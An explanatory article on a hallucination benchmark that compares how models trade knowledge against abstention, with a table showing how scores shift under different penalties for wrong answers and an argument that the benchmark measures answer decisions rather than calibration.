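Fable 5.1 gained about 41 points over Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader at the November 2025 launch, with 32 from more right answers and 9 from fewer wrong ones. Carbon gained 49 points, about 23 from more right answers and 27 from fewer wrong ones. Developers can therefore raise a model's score on the index by giving it more knowledge or by making it decline more of the questions it would get wrong.

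GPT-5 Thinking complied with the Spec on 89% of OpenAI's prompts, the best result in that test. Yet in 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort gave wrong answers to about half of the questions here, after an instruction to answer only when confident. The two tests measure very different things, and these questions are much harder than everyday ones. But OpenAI ranks confident wrong answers as the worst outcome, and a model can give many of them while still having a high average for compliance.

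In 2025, larger models generally knew more but were not always more reliable. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B, a chat model from 2024, had a higher index than the larger and newer Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was only 51%. One of the Kimi models was a reasoning model, so the result fits the evidence that training for reasoning can reduce abstention. The support is weak, though, because the models differ in many other ways.

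### Knowing more or guessing less

Fable 5.1 and Carbon represent two different balances between knowledge and caution. For every 100 questions, Fable gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones. When Fable answers, it is right about 76% of the time, compared with 93% for Carbon. Which model is preferable depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Keeping the answers fixed and changing only the penalty gives these approximate scores:

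| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 (the index) | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

Fable scores higher than the more cautious model as long as the penalty for an error is less than about half the credit for a right answer. It might therefore suit a researcher who checks every answer, but a pharmacist looking up a drug interaction would want the other model. Either model might abstain more often if the prompt stated a higher penalty, though Kalai and colleagues found that models from late 2025 did not adjust nearly enough.

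Accuracy on this test depends on how often a model answers as well as on what it knows, so Fable's higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean it knows more. If Carbon had guessed on the 37 questions it left unanswered and got a quarter of them right, its accuracy would have matched Fable's. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributes to the difference.

Caution alone does not produce a high index either. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at the 2025 launch, but its accuracy was so low that it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. In 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but was not among the top three on the index. Its index was therefore no higher than Fable's 46, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

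The hallucination rate is also a poor way to compare how often models mislead people when their accuracy differs, because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model didn't get right. Five wrong answers per 100 questions give a rate of 10% if the model gets 50 right, but 50% if it gets 90 right. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 31% to 22%, but the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 69% because Fable 5.1 got far more questions right.

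### A decision to answer is not a probability

Jackson and colleagues' benchmark records only whether a model answered, though they describe it as a measure of "knowledge calibration". A perfectly calibrated model can have a considerable hallucination rate. Suppose a model has 85% confidence on 80 questions and 10% on another 20, and both figures match its accuracy. It answers the 80, getting 68 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on the other 20. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, or 12/32 = 37.5%.

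A model can also be poorly calibrated with a hallucination rate of zero. For example, a model that answers 50 questions with 60% confidence, gets them all right and abstains on the rest is underconfident by 40 percentage points on the questions it answered. To measure calibration, testers would have to record a confidence value for every answer, including the guesses the model would have made where it abstained.

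The scoring also ignores hedges. It marks "I think it's 28.0" and "It is certainly 28.0" as equally wrong, even though OpenAI ranks the first above the second. A model that followed the Spec closely and put "I think" before its doubtful answers would get no credit for the hedge, because the grader would still count each answer as an attempt. The model could avoid the penalty for a wrong answer only by refusing to answer at all.

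People also use these models under conditions that differ from the benchmark's. In the Spec, OpenAI tells a model that lacks confidence to consider using a tool, and in one example the model searches the web before it gives the population of Paraguay. The benchmark excludes tools to measure what a model remembers. Artificial Analysis defends this choice by arguing that a model needs knowledge to search well. If a user mentions MCP, for example, the model should recognise the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, and not look up "Multi Client Persistence". Ordinary prompts also rarely tell a model that abstaining is better than being wrong. Such instructions increased abstention in the study by Kirichenko and colleagues, so deployed models may guess more often in conversation than on this test.

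These figures don't show which stage of training made a model cautious or prone to guessing. Carbon's low hallucination rate could come from training on examples of abstention, from a reward that penalises errors, or from a base model whose probabilities separate known from unknown facts unusually well. Researchers would need to test the base model and the checkpoints after each stage on the same questions to distinguish these explanations. OpenAI published a before-and-after comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, but developers rarely publish such comparisons.
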